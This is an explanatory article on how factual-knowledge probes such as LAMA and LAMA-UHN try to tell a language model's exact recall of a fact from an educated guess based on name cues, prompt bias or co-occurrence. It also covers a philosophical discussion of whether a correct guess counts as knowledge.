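# Educated guesses that pass for factual recall in language models

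## How models are tested for factual knowledge

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to assign probabilities to words in context. Because that text contains many facts, the model completes many factual sentences correctly. For example, it gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Researchers have often taken such an answer as a sign that the model stores the fact.

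A model can also answer correctly by making an educated guess, which means inferring the answer from clues that hold for many subjects. For example, it may give "French" as the native language of the actor Jean Marais simply because Jean is a French name, without any stored information about Marais. Exact recall draws on stored information about the particular subject and relation. A test that counts only right answers can't distinguish exact recall from an educated guess.

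### How a language model predicts words

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training, a program withholds a token, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the withheld token would get a slightly higher probability next time. The program repeats this many millions of times, without distinguishing facts from grammar or style. When the model has to predict "Florence" after "Dante was born in", any pattern in the surrounding words that improves the prediction is useful, whether or not it amounts to a fact about Dante.

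Models differ in which surrounding words they can use. Left-to-right models, such as the GPT family, predict each token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole sentence is then the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities: p(w1, …, wN) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × … × p(wN | w1, …, wN−1). These models can generate text by repeatedly predicting a token and appending it to the text.

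A masked language model predicts missing words from the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Most of the early work on factual knowledge tested this model. During training, the program picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model has to predict the originals (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). A mask marker replaces 80% of the chosen tokens, and the rest are either replaced by a random token or left unchanged. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and was trained on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). The larger version, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters, which is very small by present standards.

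Most of today's chatbots are left-to-right models, but diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens, still learn by a version of masked prediction in which the share of hidden tokens varies. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies how two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, retrieve facts.

### From a triple to a score

A knowledge probe gives a model the subject and relation of a fact and checks whether the model supplies the object. The facts usually come from a knowledge base, a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, is the usual source. A relation is a connection between two things. *50,000 Lessons on How to Read* (Orr, 2013) gives the example of the spouse relation between Jim Henson and Jane Henson.

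*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) uses the triple (Jean Marais, native language, French) as its running example. To test a model on this fact, a researcher writes one template for the whole relation, "The native language of [X] is [Y]." A program replaces [X] with the subject and [Y] with the mask marker, which produces a fill-in-the-blank question: "The native language of Jean Marais is ____." The model assigns a probability to every candidate word for the blank, and the most probable word counts as its answer. The model scores 1 if that word is "French" and 0 otherwise.

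This score is precision at 1, or P@1. The more lenient P@k counts an answer as correct if the right word is anywhere among the model's top k predictions. Poerner and colleagues renamed the measure Hits@k because "precision" has a different meaning in information retrieval, and both names are in use. The choice of k matters when candidates are close. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____", BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence second, with practically the same probability. The right answer is Florence, so the model is marked wrong at k = 1 and correct at k = 10.

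The overall score is calculated by averaging results within each relation, then averaging across relations. For example, on one small question set, BERT-large correctly answered 16.1% of 2,937 questions about birthplaces, 1.4% of 1,825 about birth dates, and 14.0% of 765 about places of death. Its reported score is (16.1 + 1.4 + 14.0) / 3 = 10.5%, whereas pooling all 5,527 questions would give about 11%. The difference is small here, but because a relation with a few hundred questions counts as much as one with a thousand, a shortcut that works on one small relation can change the overall score.

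For a left-to-right model, the blank has to come last. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses templates of this form for 97 relations, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and lets the model continue freely. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model got 32.4% right, while random continuations would score close to zero.

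### LAMA and the claim of 2019

The LAMA benchmark (LAnguage Model Analysis) made this kind of test standard. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), drawing on four sources. Google-RE, a Google dataset of facts that human judges checked against Wikipedia, supplied birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. T-REx, a much larger collection, links Wikidata triples to Wikipedia sentences automatically; LAMA uses 41 of its relations, with at most 1,000 facts each. ConceptNet supplied common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly", and the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD supplied 305 questions. Later work on factual knowledge has mostly used the T-REx part.

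LAMA accepts only single-token answers. Petroni and colleagues explained that generating several tokens involves extra settings that would blur the measurement. To compare several models fairly, they also restricted the candidates to about 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared. These restrictions narrowed the range of facts LAMA could test. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, took the names of 194 member states of the United Nations and found that the single-token rule would exclude 32% of them for one version of BERT and 88% for RoBERTa, a later masked model. The remaining answers tend to be common words, such as the names of well-known countries, major languages and big cities, which are also the easiest to guess.

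Petroni and colleagues compared BERT with a relation extractor, a more conventional program that reads sentences and pulls out subject-relation-object triples. They gave the extractor the sentences that express the test facts, along with an oracle that matched names for it. The matching was so lenient that the extractor could get credit for the right object after finding any relation of the right type in the sentence, even with the wrong subject or object. BERT had no text to consult and had to answer from its parameters. The comparison also included a frequency baseline, which ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for the relation.

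| Question set | Questions | Commonest answer | Extractor with oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0% | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.3% |

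Petroni and colleagues concluded from the totals that BERT-large held relational knowledge comparable to that of a knowledge base extracted from text, and suggested that language models "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases". A large literature on "language models as knowledge bases" followed.

The same table gives reason for caution, because always giving the most common answer scores 22.0% on T-REx, about two thirds of BERT-large's score, without using any information about the subject. Wiland and colleagues point out, for example, that Antarctica is the right answer 72% of the time in the relation linking places to continents, because Wikidata lists a great many small Antarctic islands. On many-to-many relations, such as which countries share a border, BERT-large hardly beat this baseline. The strongest evidence that it does recall facts comes from one-to-one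 relations, such as capital cities, where it got about three quarters of the answers right, a score no default answer could reach.

BERT-large did poorly on birth dates, which are hard to work out from a person's name or nationality. It got 1.4% right, slightly less than the 1.9% scored by always giving the most common answer, even though its training text included Wikipedia, which states the dates. Dates may be hard for other reasons, but this is the pattern one would expect if much of the success on birthplaces came from inference. Petroni and colleagues also found that BERT-large did better on T-REx when the answer word was frequent in the training text, while the frequency of the subject made no such difference. A model that was recalling facts about subjects would presumably do better on those it had seen more often. They said that BERT might not be right for the right reasons, and might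 have learned which objects tend to appear near which subjects.

In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) argued against replacing knowledge bases with language models. A user can look up whether a knowledge base contains a fact, and usually where the fact came from, while a language model only returns probabilities. For example, when asked for awards that Alan Turing had won, GPT-3, then one of the largest models, ranked the Turing Award first, though it is named after him and he never received it. They concluded that language models cannot separate facts from correlations, and proposed using them to check new entries in a knowledge base.

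The models in these early tests are out of date, but the method is still in use. Wiland and colleagues replaced the single blank with complete sentences, one for each possible answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu"), and took the sentence the model scored as most probable as its choice. This works for both masked and left-to-right models and allows answers of any length. They also balanced the answers within each relation and removed subjects whose names resemble the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a product of Apple. A filter based on spelling would miss names that hint at the answer without resembling it, as "Jean" does for "French". Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik ran the test on BERT and on recent models including Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026). Researchers also still try to build knowledge bases from language models,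 as in *REAP* (2026).

### From a right answer to a stored fact

Petroni and colleagues define a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. *KAMEL*, a 2022 probe by Kalo and Fichtel, states the same convention: if the top prediction is right, "we assume that the LM knows the respective fact".

As a working definition this is harmless. It becomes an inference, and a shaky one, once "knows" means that the model has stored this fact about this subject. Three kinds of clue can produce the right answer without that:

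- A name cue is information about the answer in the subject's name, as when "Jean" points to French; Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN, a version of LAMA without such helpful names, to measure the effect.
- Prompt bias is a model's tendency to give certain answers to a question wording whatever the subject, so that a model with a leaning towards "Antarctica" would do well on LAMA's continent questions.
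- Co-occurrence is the appearance of two words or names in the same passages, which can make one a likely answer to a question about the other even if no passage states the relation between them.

The probability that a model attaches to its answer does not show whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it. Kissling and colleagues compared this probability with how often the answers were right. The two differed by about 45 percentage points on average for BERT-large, and by about 9 for Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger left-to-right model. Even a probability that matched the model's accuracy would give only the chance that an answer is correct, and a guess from a good clue is often correct.

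Another approach is training-data attribution, a group of methods that estimate which training examples led a model to give an output. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to factual statements and called the task fact tracing.

These methods estimate influence, the change in a model's output that adding or removing a training example would cause. Researchers rely on estimates because measuring influence directly would mean retraining the model without the example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this requires one full training run for every example, and Chang and colleagues' training set had 365 million examples.

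A proponent is a training example that an attribution method ranks as raising the probability of the answer. An entailing document is one whose text states or implies the fact. For example, Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. A passage can be a proponent without being an entailing document, or the reverse, because attribution methods estimate a passage's effect on the model, not whether its content supports the fact.

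## What separates remembering a fact from guessing it

A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" correctly names the birthplace of the author of the Pippi Longstocking books. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to point out that two different processes could produce the answer. The model may have stored where Lindgren was born, or it may tend to place people with Swedish-sounding names in Sweden. One way to tell these apart is to ask what the model would have answered if its training text, or her name, had been different.

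### Definitions that a test can check

In exact recall, the model's answer depends on training passages that state or imply this fact about this person. If those passages had given a different country, the model would have answered with that country.

An educated guess depends on texts about other people. A model that places Astrid Lindgren in Sweden because of her name has learned from texts about other Astrids and Lindgrens, and it would give the same answer if it had never read about her.

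In a random guess, no clue favours the answer over others of the same type. For example, the model may produce a country only because the blank needs one. Small changes in wording should then be enough to change the answer, so Saynova and colleagues treat an answer as guesswork unless it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the question.

Rewording the question can't separate recall from an educated guess, because every version contains Lindgren's name and the model can guess from that. Rewording can expose a very narrow kind of memory, though. A model may have stored the string "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" and still fail to complete "Astrid Lindgren is originally from". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, count this as a shortcut too, since the model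 has memorised an utterance without learning the link from subject and relation to object that exact recall requires.

### Three counterfactual tests

If a researcher could retrain the model as often as necessary, three changes to the training data would help separate recall from guessing. The researcher could delete every text about Lindgren, change her birthplace to Portugal in those texts, or keep all the facts about her but give her a Portuguese name.

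| Change before retraining | If the model recalls | If it guesses from the name | If it guesses at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every text about her | No longer favours "Sweden" | "Sweden" | Any country |
| Alter her birthplace to Portugal | "Portugal" | "Sweden" | Any country |
| Give her a Portuguese name | "Sweden" | "Portugal" or "Brazil" | Any country |

The new name has to replace the old one in both the training text and the question. Otherwise the question would name someone the model had never read about, and recall would be impossible.

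The alteration also has to be made in the training text, because a model can read a statement in its prompt regardless of what it has stored. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three current commercial models short texts that assigned famous people the wrong job, age or country, describing one, for example, as a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the names, but when they labelled these texts they never gave the remembered fact in place of the stated one. An experimenter who altered only the prompt would wrongly conclude that the models had no memory of these people.

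Texts about Lindgren often mention Sweden in connection with her language, her readers and her home in Stockholm, so a model could learn to associate her with Sweden without learning where she was born. Deleting every text about her can't distinguish this co-occurrence from recall, because the answer would disappear in either case. A better test is to change only the passages that state or imply her birthplace, so that they point to Portugal. A model that recalls the fact should then answer "Portugal", while one that relies on co-occurrence should still answer "Sweden". The two kinds of evidence are hard to separate in practice, because a sentence about her childhood on a Swedish farm implies her birthplace and also mentions Sweden.

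Researchers have run a version of the deletion test on whole documents. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of a document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

For each of three text collections, researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of about 300. Its score was the difference between the two groups in the share of its tokens they predicted correctly. One press release in capital letters scored 0.65, a gap of 65 percentage points. Near-identical notices about stock options scored below 0.04, because models that had missed one notice had seen others like it. *TRAP* (2026), a paper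 on privacy, explains that both groups train on the same kind of data, so whatever they could learn about the document from the rest of the data cancels out.

This helps catch guesses, since general patterns in Swedish names are part of "the rest of the data". But the measure also gives low scores to facts that many documents repeat. Removing one article about Lindgren would change very little, even for a model that recalls her birthplace. A deletion test for her birthplace therefore has to remove every text about her, which is much harder.

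Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no retraining. They start from Bayes' rule for an opening p and a continuation s:

P(s | p) = P(p | s) × P(s) / P(p).

A model can give a continuation s a high probability after an opening p simply because s is common everywhere. For example, it may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because John Doe is a stock name. Tiwari and colleagues therefore divide this probability, P(s | p), by the average probability of s after openings drawn at random from the training data. They count the sequence as memorised only if both P(s | p) and this ratio are high. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorised failed this test.

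Random openings control well for default answers but poorly for name cues. "Sweden" is far more likely after "Astrid Lindgren was born in" than after a random opening, whether the model recalls her birthplace or guesses it from her name. Controlling for name cues requires a comparison with other names of the same kind, in this case Swedish-sounding ones.

Wang and Song built such controls for 995 public figures, including an invented name matched on region and gender for each. In one part of the study, the text contained no relevant information, only details such as the person having joined a choir, and the models were told to label only what the text supported. One of the three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, still gave the famous person's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often under the famous name than under the invented one. For country, the difference was 6.8 points. Since the invented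 name comes from the same region, these differences reflect knowledge of the person. They understate how much the model knows, because it was told not to use outside knowledge.

### When memory and the name both contribute

Lindgren herself is a difficult case because she is so famous that a large model has very probably stored her birthplace, but it could also infer the same answer from her name. After deletion, the model would still answer "Sweden", this time from the name, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it had been guessing all along. With alteration, the stored statement and the name support different answers. If the retrained model answers "Portugal", the stored statement has outweighed the name. If it answers "Sweden", the result is ambiguous, because the model may have stored nothing or may have a memory too weak to overcome the name. Probabilities are more informative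 than top answers here, since a fall in the probability of "Sweden" from 99% to 80% after deletion would mean that the texts about her had contributed something.

The answer "Portugal" shows that a model can learn the birthplace from these texts, which is good but not conclusive evidence that the original model did. Training adjusts a model more when it predicts a word badly. If a model already predicts "Sweden" after a Swedish name, training on the true birthplace changes it little, whereas training on "Portugal" might leave a stronger trace. The altered model could therefore recall "Portugal" even if the original model only guessed "Sweden" from the name.

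Some names contain the answer. A model asked which country the Australian Senate belongs to can copy it from the question, so deleting the texts that state the fact won't affect its answer. Changing the texts to place the Australian Senate in another country would produce an odd corpus, and a model might still copy the name. Only renaming helps. If every text used a neutral invented name for the chamber, the model would have to remember where it was. Misleading names provide the same test without any changes to the texts. Panama hats come from Ecuador, so a model that answers "Ecuador" can't have copied it from the name.

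For an obscure person, a weak memory and a clue from the name may produce the answer only when combined. Imagine a translator called Karin Ekdahl, born in Sweden, whom the training text mentions twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only three possible answers, and that from the wording of the question alone the model gives the United States a probability of 80% and Sweden and Finland 10% each. Compared with someone born in the United States, someone born in Sweden is six times as likely to have her name, and someone born in Finland, where a minority speaks Swedish, is twice as likely. The faint trace of the two mentions fits Sweden five times as well as it fits either of the other countries.

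If the name and the trace are independent once the country is given, Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting probability of each country by its two factors:

- Sweden: 0.10 × 6 × 5 = 3.0
- Finland: 0.10 × 2 × 1 = 0.2
- United States: 0.80 × 1 × 1 = 0.8

These add up to 4.0, and dividing each by the total gives 75%, 5% and 20%. The other rows leave out a factor, except the last, which moves the memory's factor of five from Sweden to Finland.

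| Available clues (invented numbers) | Sweden | Finland | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Wording and name (texts deleted) | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Wording and memory (neutral new name) | 36% | 7% | 57% |
| Wording, name and memory | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Wording, name and altered memory | 25% | 42% | 33% |

The answer changes from Sweden to the United States if we delete the texts, which looks like recall, but also if we give her a neutral name, which looks like guessing. Both results are correct, because the model needed both clues to answer Sweden. The odds of Sweden against the United States started at 1 to 8. The name multiplied them by six and the memory by five, giving 30 to 8. For such an answer, we should ask how much each clue contributed. A real model may not combine clues by Bayes' rule, but any model that adds up evidence from several clues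 can give an answer that depends on more than one of them.

### Whether a correct guess is knowledge

Against the convention that a right answer counts as knowledge, there is a philosophical argument that a model guessing from a name doesn't know the fact, even when it is right:

1. To know a fact, one must have a belief that varies with it: had the fact been otherwise, one would not have held the belief.
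2. A model that guesses from the name would answer "Sweden" even if Lindgren had been born in Portugal, since she would still have been called Astrid Lindgren.
3. Its answer therefore does not vary with the fact.
4. So the model does not know where Lindgren was born.

The first premise is the sensitivity condition, which the philosopher Robert Nozick defended in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls a belief sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Applying the condition means imagining the smallest change that would make the fact false. Lindgren's mother, for example, might have given birth during a stay in Lisbon and brought the baby home to Sweden. Biographies and encyclopedias would then have listed Lisbon as her birthplace, and a model that recalls her birthplace would have learned Lisbon from them. So exact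 recall meets the condition, but the name-based guess does not. The alteration test is in effect an experimental version of Nozick's condition, since it gives the model the texts that people would have written if the fact had been different.

This kind of sensitivity depends entirely on texts written before training ended. Reynolds (2026) notes in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that after training, a change in the world cannot affect the output of a model that works from text alone. He also argues that the same sentence can have strong or weak support depending on how it was produced. For example, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is well supported if it comes from a calibrated assay, but not if a model writes it because such numbers are typical of lab reports.

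The second premise doesn't hold for every name. If the Australian Senate had belonged to another country, it would have had another name, so an answer copied from the name would vary with the fact. Native languages are an intermediate case. If Jean Marais had grown up speaking Polish, his parents might well not have called him Jean. The argument works best for facts such as birthplaces, which could easily have been different without changing the name.

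Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge because it leads to verdicts that are hard to accept together. By this requirement, George knows that he has hands, since he would notice if he lost them, but he can't know that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, since the demon would make him believe he wasn't. Ernest Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, which requires a belief to be true in all nearby possible situations in which one holds it. Whether a guess about Lindgren is safe depends on whether a situation in which she was born abroad counts as nearby, and the definition doesn't settle that.

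Opinion among researchers doesn't settle the matter either. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, on five definitions of knowledge. The definition closest to the practice of factual probing was knowledge as true belief, which 49% of the philosophers disagreed with and 52% of the computer scientists agreed with. The philosophers' most popular definition, with 62% in agreement, was true belief reached through intellectual virtue, which excludes getting the right answer by accident. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Sensitivity was not among the five definitions, and the paper cites Nozick for knowledge as justified true belief instead. The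 survey therefore shows that many respondents want more than a right answer, but not that they would accept the first premise.

Fierro and colleagues point out that the strict version of the true-belief definition also requires consistent answers to related questions. This requirement would exclude few guesses based on names. A model that places Lindgren in Sweden because of her name would also guess that she spoke Swedish and held Swedish citizenship, and all three answers would be consistent.

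The guess can be defended on the grounds that good statistics justify belief. Suppose that 95% of people with names like Lindgren's were born in Sweden, and the model assigns its answer a probability of 95%. The model has relevant evidence and weighs it correctly. On a reliabilist view, knowledge requires only a true belief from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so the answer could even count as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues mention a well-calibrated probability, one that matches how often the answers are right, as a possible form of justification. Philosophers broadly agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* collects statements to that effect from Bertrand Russell onwards, but an answer that is right 95% of the time is hardly lucky in the way that a correct call of a coin toss is.

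The reply to this objection comes from work on statistical evidence in court. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) compare two ways of showing that a bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as the company's. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. The probability is the same in both cases, but courts accept the eyewitness's testimony and typically refuse to decide a case on the ownership figure alone.

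The same contrast appears outside the law. Someone who holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance, and hasn't seen the result, doesn't know that it lost. Someone who has checked the newspaper does seem to know, even if the chance of a misprint makes the probability that the ticket won the same in both cases. If two beliefs can be equally probable and only one of them is knowledge, good calibration can't be enough for knowledge. Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds of the lottery would have been the same. An answer based on Lindgren's name is like the belief based on the odds, and an answer based on texts about her is like the belief based on the newspaper.

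The philosopher Martin Smith explains the difference by considering what happens when the evidence is misleading. If the bus turns out to belong to another company, the eyewitness's mistake needs an explanation, whereas the market share was bound to mislead in about 30% of cases. Similarly, if a language model recalls a wrong birthplace, someone can look for a faulty document or an error in learning. If it wrongly guesses that a person was born in Sweden because they have a Swedish name, there may be no error to find, since some people with Swedish names are born elsewhere.

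On this reply, a guess can still be reasonable and very likely true. Enoch and colleagues claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, not that knowledge always requires sensitivity. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defended that account against Michael Pardo, who holds that safety is what matters in court. The 2012 paper argues that knowledge should not matter to the law for its own sake. It would be perverse to choose a court system that convicts only on knowledge over one that convicts fewer innocent people. By the same reasoning, a user who only wants as many right answers as possible should prefer an accurate guess to an unreliable memory.

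The argument shows that guessed and remembered answers fail in different ways. A model that guesses from names will be wrong about the people whose lives don't fit their names, however accurate it is on average. But the argument doesn't prove that an educated guess can never be knowledge, and a reliabilist has good reason to resist it.

### When a model ought to guess

Elazar and colleagues consider whether the training data contains the fact. Their example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, whose Italian name might lead a model to give "Rome" as his birthplace. If the training text never gives the birthplace, the model has to guess, and a good model will make an educated guess instead of a random one. But if the text does give it, a model that relies on the name is failing to express what it could have learned.

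Evidence of guessing therefore does not by itself show that a model is bad. A researcher also has to know whether the tested facts were in the training text. Elazar and colleagues used facts from a knowledge base built on Wikipedia. The models had been trained on Wikipedia, so the researchers took the effects they measured as a sign that the models had not generalised properly from it.

That reading depends only on whether a fact appears in the training text, which is too simple a test for rare facts. A model with limited capacity can't store every detail that appears once among billions of words, and an educated guess is again the best it can do for a detail it has lost. Calling a guess a failure is much more justified when the texts repeat the fact often, as they do for Fermi and Lindgren, than when they mention it once.

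## Clues in names, and the filter that removes them

Poerner and colleagues changed the questions in LAMA to see how far a model's answers depend on names, which takes less computation than retraining the model. They introduce the problem with a quiz. Suppose someone who claims to know a lot of facts tells you that the actor Jean Marais was a native speaker of French. That's correct, but Jean is a typical French name, so you ask about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor whose surname sounds Italian. The person answers "Italian". They have scored 50%, but you would now doubt that they knew the first answer.

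BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT, gave the same two answers. Poerner and colleagues compared its answers for five French-speaking actors with those of four models that build on it and also use entity vectors. An entity vector is a list of numbers that represents one particular person or thing, whatever its name looks like. Two of the models, ERNIE and KnowBert, came from other research groups. Poerner and colleagues developed the other two, which are both versions of E-BERT.

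| Actor | BERT-base | KnowBert | ERNIE | E-BERT-concat (name and vector) | E-BERT-replace (vector only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean Marais | French | French | French | French | French |
| Daniel Ceccaldi | Italian | Italian | French | French | French |
| Orane Demazis | Albanian | French | French | French | French |
| Sylvia Lopez | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish | French |
| Annick Alane | English | English | English | French | French |

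"Italian" for Ceccaldi and "Spanish" for Lopez look like guesses from the surname. "Albanian" for Orane Demazis is harder to explain that way, and five hand-picked examples can't show how often BERT relies on names. To measure that, Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN by running the LAMA questions through two filters.

### How the two filters work

The string filter deletes a question if the correct answer appears anywhere in the subject's name, ignoring case. For example, it deletes "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____" because the answer is Fiat. It removed 12% of all questions, but 81% of those about manufacturers, 75% of those about what a thing is named after, and 73% of those about the jurisdiction to which something, such as the Australian Senate, applies.

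Comparing spellings doesn't help with Jean Marais, so a second filter uses BERT's own associations with names. It covers seven relations: native language, language used, nationality, and place of birth and place of death in both T-REx and Google-RE. For each question that the string filter has left in, it works as follows:

1. Split the person's name at the spaces.
2. Insert each part separately into the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following language: ____". For nationality, and for places of birth and death, "country" or "city" replaces "language".
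3. Take BERT's three most probable answers for each part.
4. Delete the question if the correct answer is among the three for any part of the name.

The answer to "The native language of Tommy Nilsson is ____" is Swedish. The string filter keeps this question because "Swedish" doesn't occur in "Tommy Nilsson". The person-name filter then checks each part of the name. BERT doesn't rank Swedish among its top three languages for "Tommy", but it ranks Swedish first for "Nilsson", and one match is enough for the filter to remove the question. For Fulvio Tomizza, an author who wrote in Italian, BERT ranks Italian first for both parts of the name.

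Together, the filters removed 63% of the questions about language used, 58% of those about native language and 56% of those about nationality. The person-name filter removed nearly all of these. According to Poerner and colleagues' question counts for each relation, about 32,000 of some 39,600 questions remained.

### What happened to the scores

The scores below are averages over 44 relations, 41 from T-REx and three from Google-RE.

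| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | KnowBert | ERNIE | E-BERT-concat | E-BERT-replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 30.6% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 36.2% | 29.1% |
| After the string filter | 22.3% | 24.6% | 25.6% | 25.5% | 32.6% | 29.2% |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.7% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

BERT-base lost nine points, nearly a third of its score. The person-name filter makes a difference of about two points in this table because it applies to only seven of the 44 relations. But on native language, it cut BERT-base's score from 72.1% to 45.8%, and on language used, from 65.0% to 37.7%.

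Nationality questions contribute nothing to the fall, because BERT-base scored 0.0% on them both before and after the filter removed more than half of them. One question reads "Harumi Inoue is a ____ citizen", and the answer counted as correct is "Japan", although the natural English word here is "Japanese".

The filtered set also separates models that score similarly on the full one. On the full set of questions about language used, BERT-large scored 63.6%, slightly below BERT-base at 65.0%. On the questions that survived the filter, BERT-large led by 51.5% to 37.7%. The original average did not show this considerable advantage on questions where the name was less helpful.

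### A model that never sees the name

A lower score on LAMA-UHN could simply mean that the remaining questions are harder. E-BERT-replace helps check this because it takes the same questions without the names.

Its entity vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that assigns vectors to both words and Wikipedia pages, using the words that appear near each other, the links between pages and the words that go with each page. BERT has different vectors for its tokens, so Poerner and colleagues needed a translation from one system to the other. They looked for the matrix W that makes the following sum as small as possible over all words x that both systems contain:

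Σ ‖W · (Wikipedia2Vec vector of x) − (BERT vector of x)‖².

They then multiplied the vector for Jean Marais's Wikipedia page by W and put the result where the tokens of his name would have been, leaving BERT itself unchanged. E-BERT-replace lost only about one point on the questions that survived the filter, which suggests that much of BERT's loss comes from names. If those questions were harder for other reasons, E-BERT-replace should have lost more.

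E-BERT-replace's steady average doesn't mean that it recalls more facts than BERT, though. It receives a vector instead of the name, so it can't copy "Fiat" out of "Fiat Multipla" and had no easy points to lose to the string filter. On the full set of manufacturer questions, it got 41.6% right, against 85.6% for BERT-base. It also differs from BERT by more than the missing name, because the vector adds information from Wikipedia. A vector that places Marais close to French cinema might lead the model to "French" without any record of his native language. For 6% of the questions there was no vector, so the model used the name.

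The averages also conceal large differences between relations. From the scores and question counts before and after filtering, one can work out how each model did on the deleted questions:

| Relation (T-REx) | BERT-base, deleted | BERT-base, kept | E-BERT-replace, deleted | E-BERT-replace, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 99% | 31% | 41% | 43% |
| Native language | 92% | 46% | 89% | 82% |
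| Language used | 81% | 38% | 61% | 43% |
| Place of birth | 59% | 10% | 47% | 20% |

The evidence for manufacturers is very strong. BERT-base got nearly all of the deleted questions right with the name, but without it those questions were no easier than the others. The results for native-language questions are similar, with a gap of 46 points for BERT-base and only 7 for E-BERT-replace.

On birthplaces, however, E-BERT-replace also scored 27 points higher on the deleted questions than on the ones that were kept, although it didn't see the names. This is probably because the person-name filter deletes a question when the right city is among BERT's first three suggestions, which tend to be large cities. A question about someone born in Paris is therefore more likely to be deleted than one about someone born in a small town, and "Paris" is an easier answer whether or not the model sees the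 name. So about half of BERT's 49-point gap on birthplaces could have nothing to do with names.

### Why a lower score does not prove guessing

The same thing can happen to a model that never guesses. Imagine a model that is nothing but a lookup table, and a test with 200 questions about people's native languages. Half of the people have names typical of their language. Suppose that these happen to include more film stars, so that the table contains 80 of them, but only 40 of the other hundred. (All the numbers are invented.)

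| Questions | Number | In the table | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with typical names | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| People with other names | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 60% |

None of the model's score came from names, yet deleting the people with typical names lowers it from 60% to 40%. The score falls because the table covered those people better than the others. Using the size of the drop to measure guessing would wrongly attribute a third of the original score to names. A drop is evidence of guessing only to the extent that the deleted questions aren't easier for some other reason, which is why a control matters.

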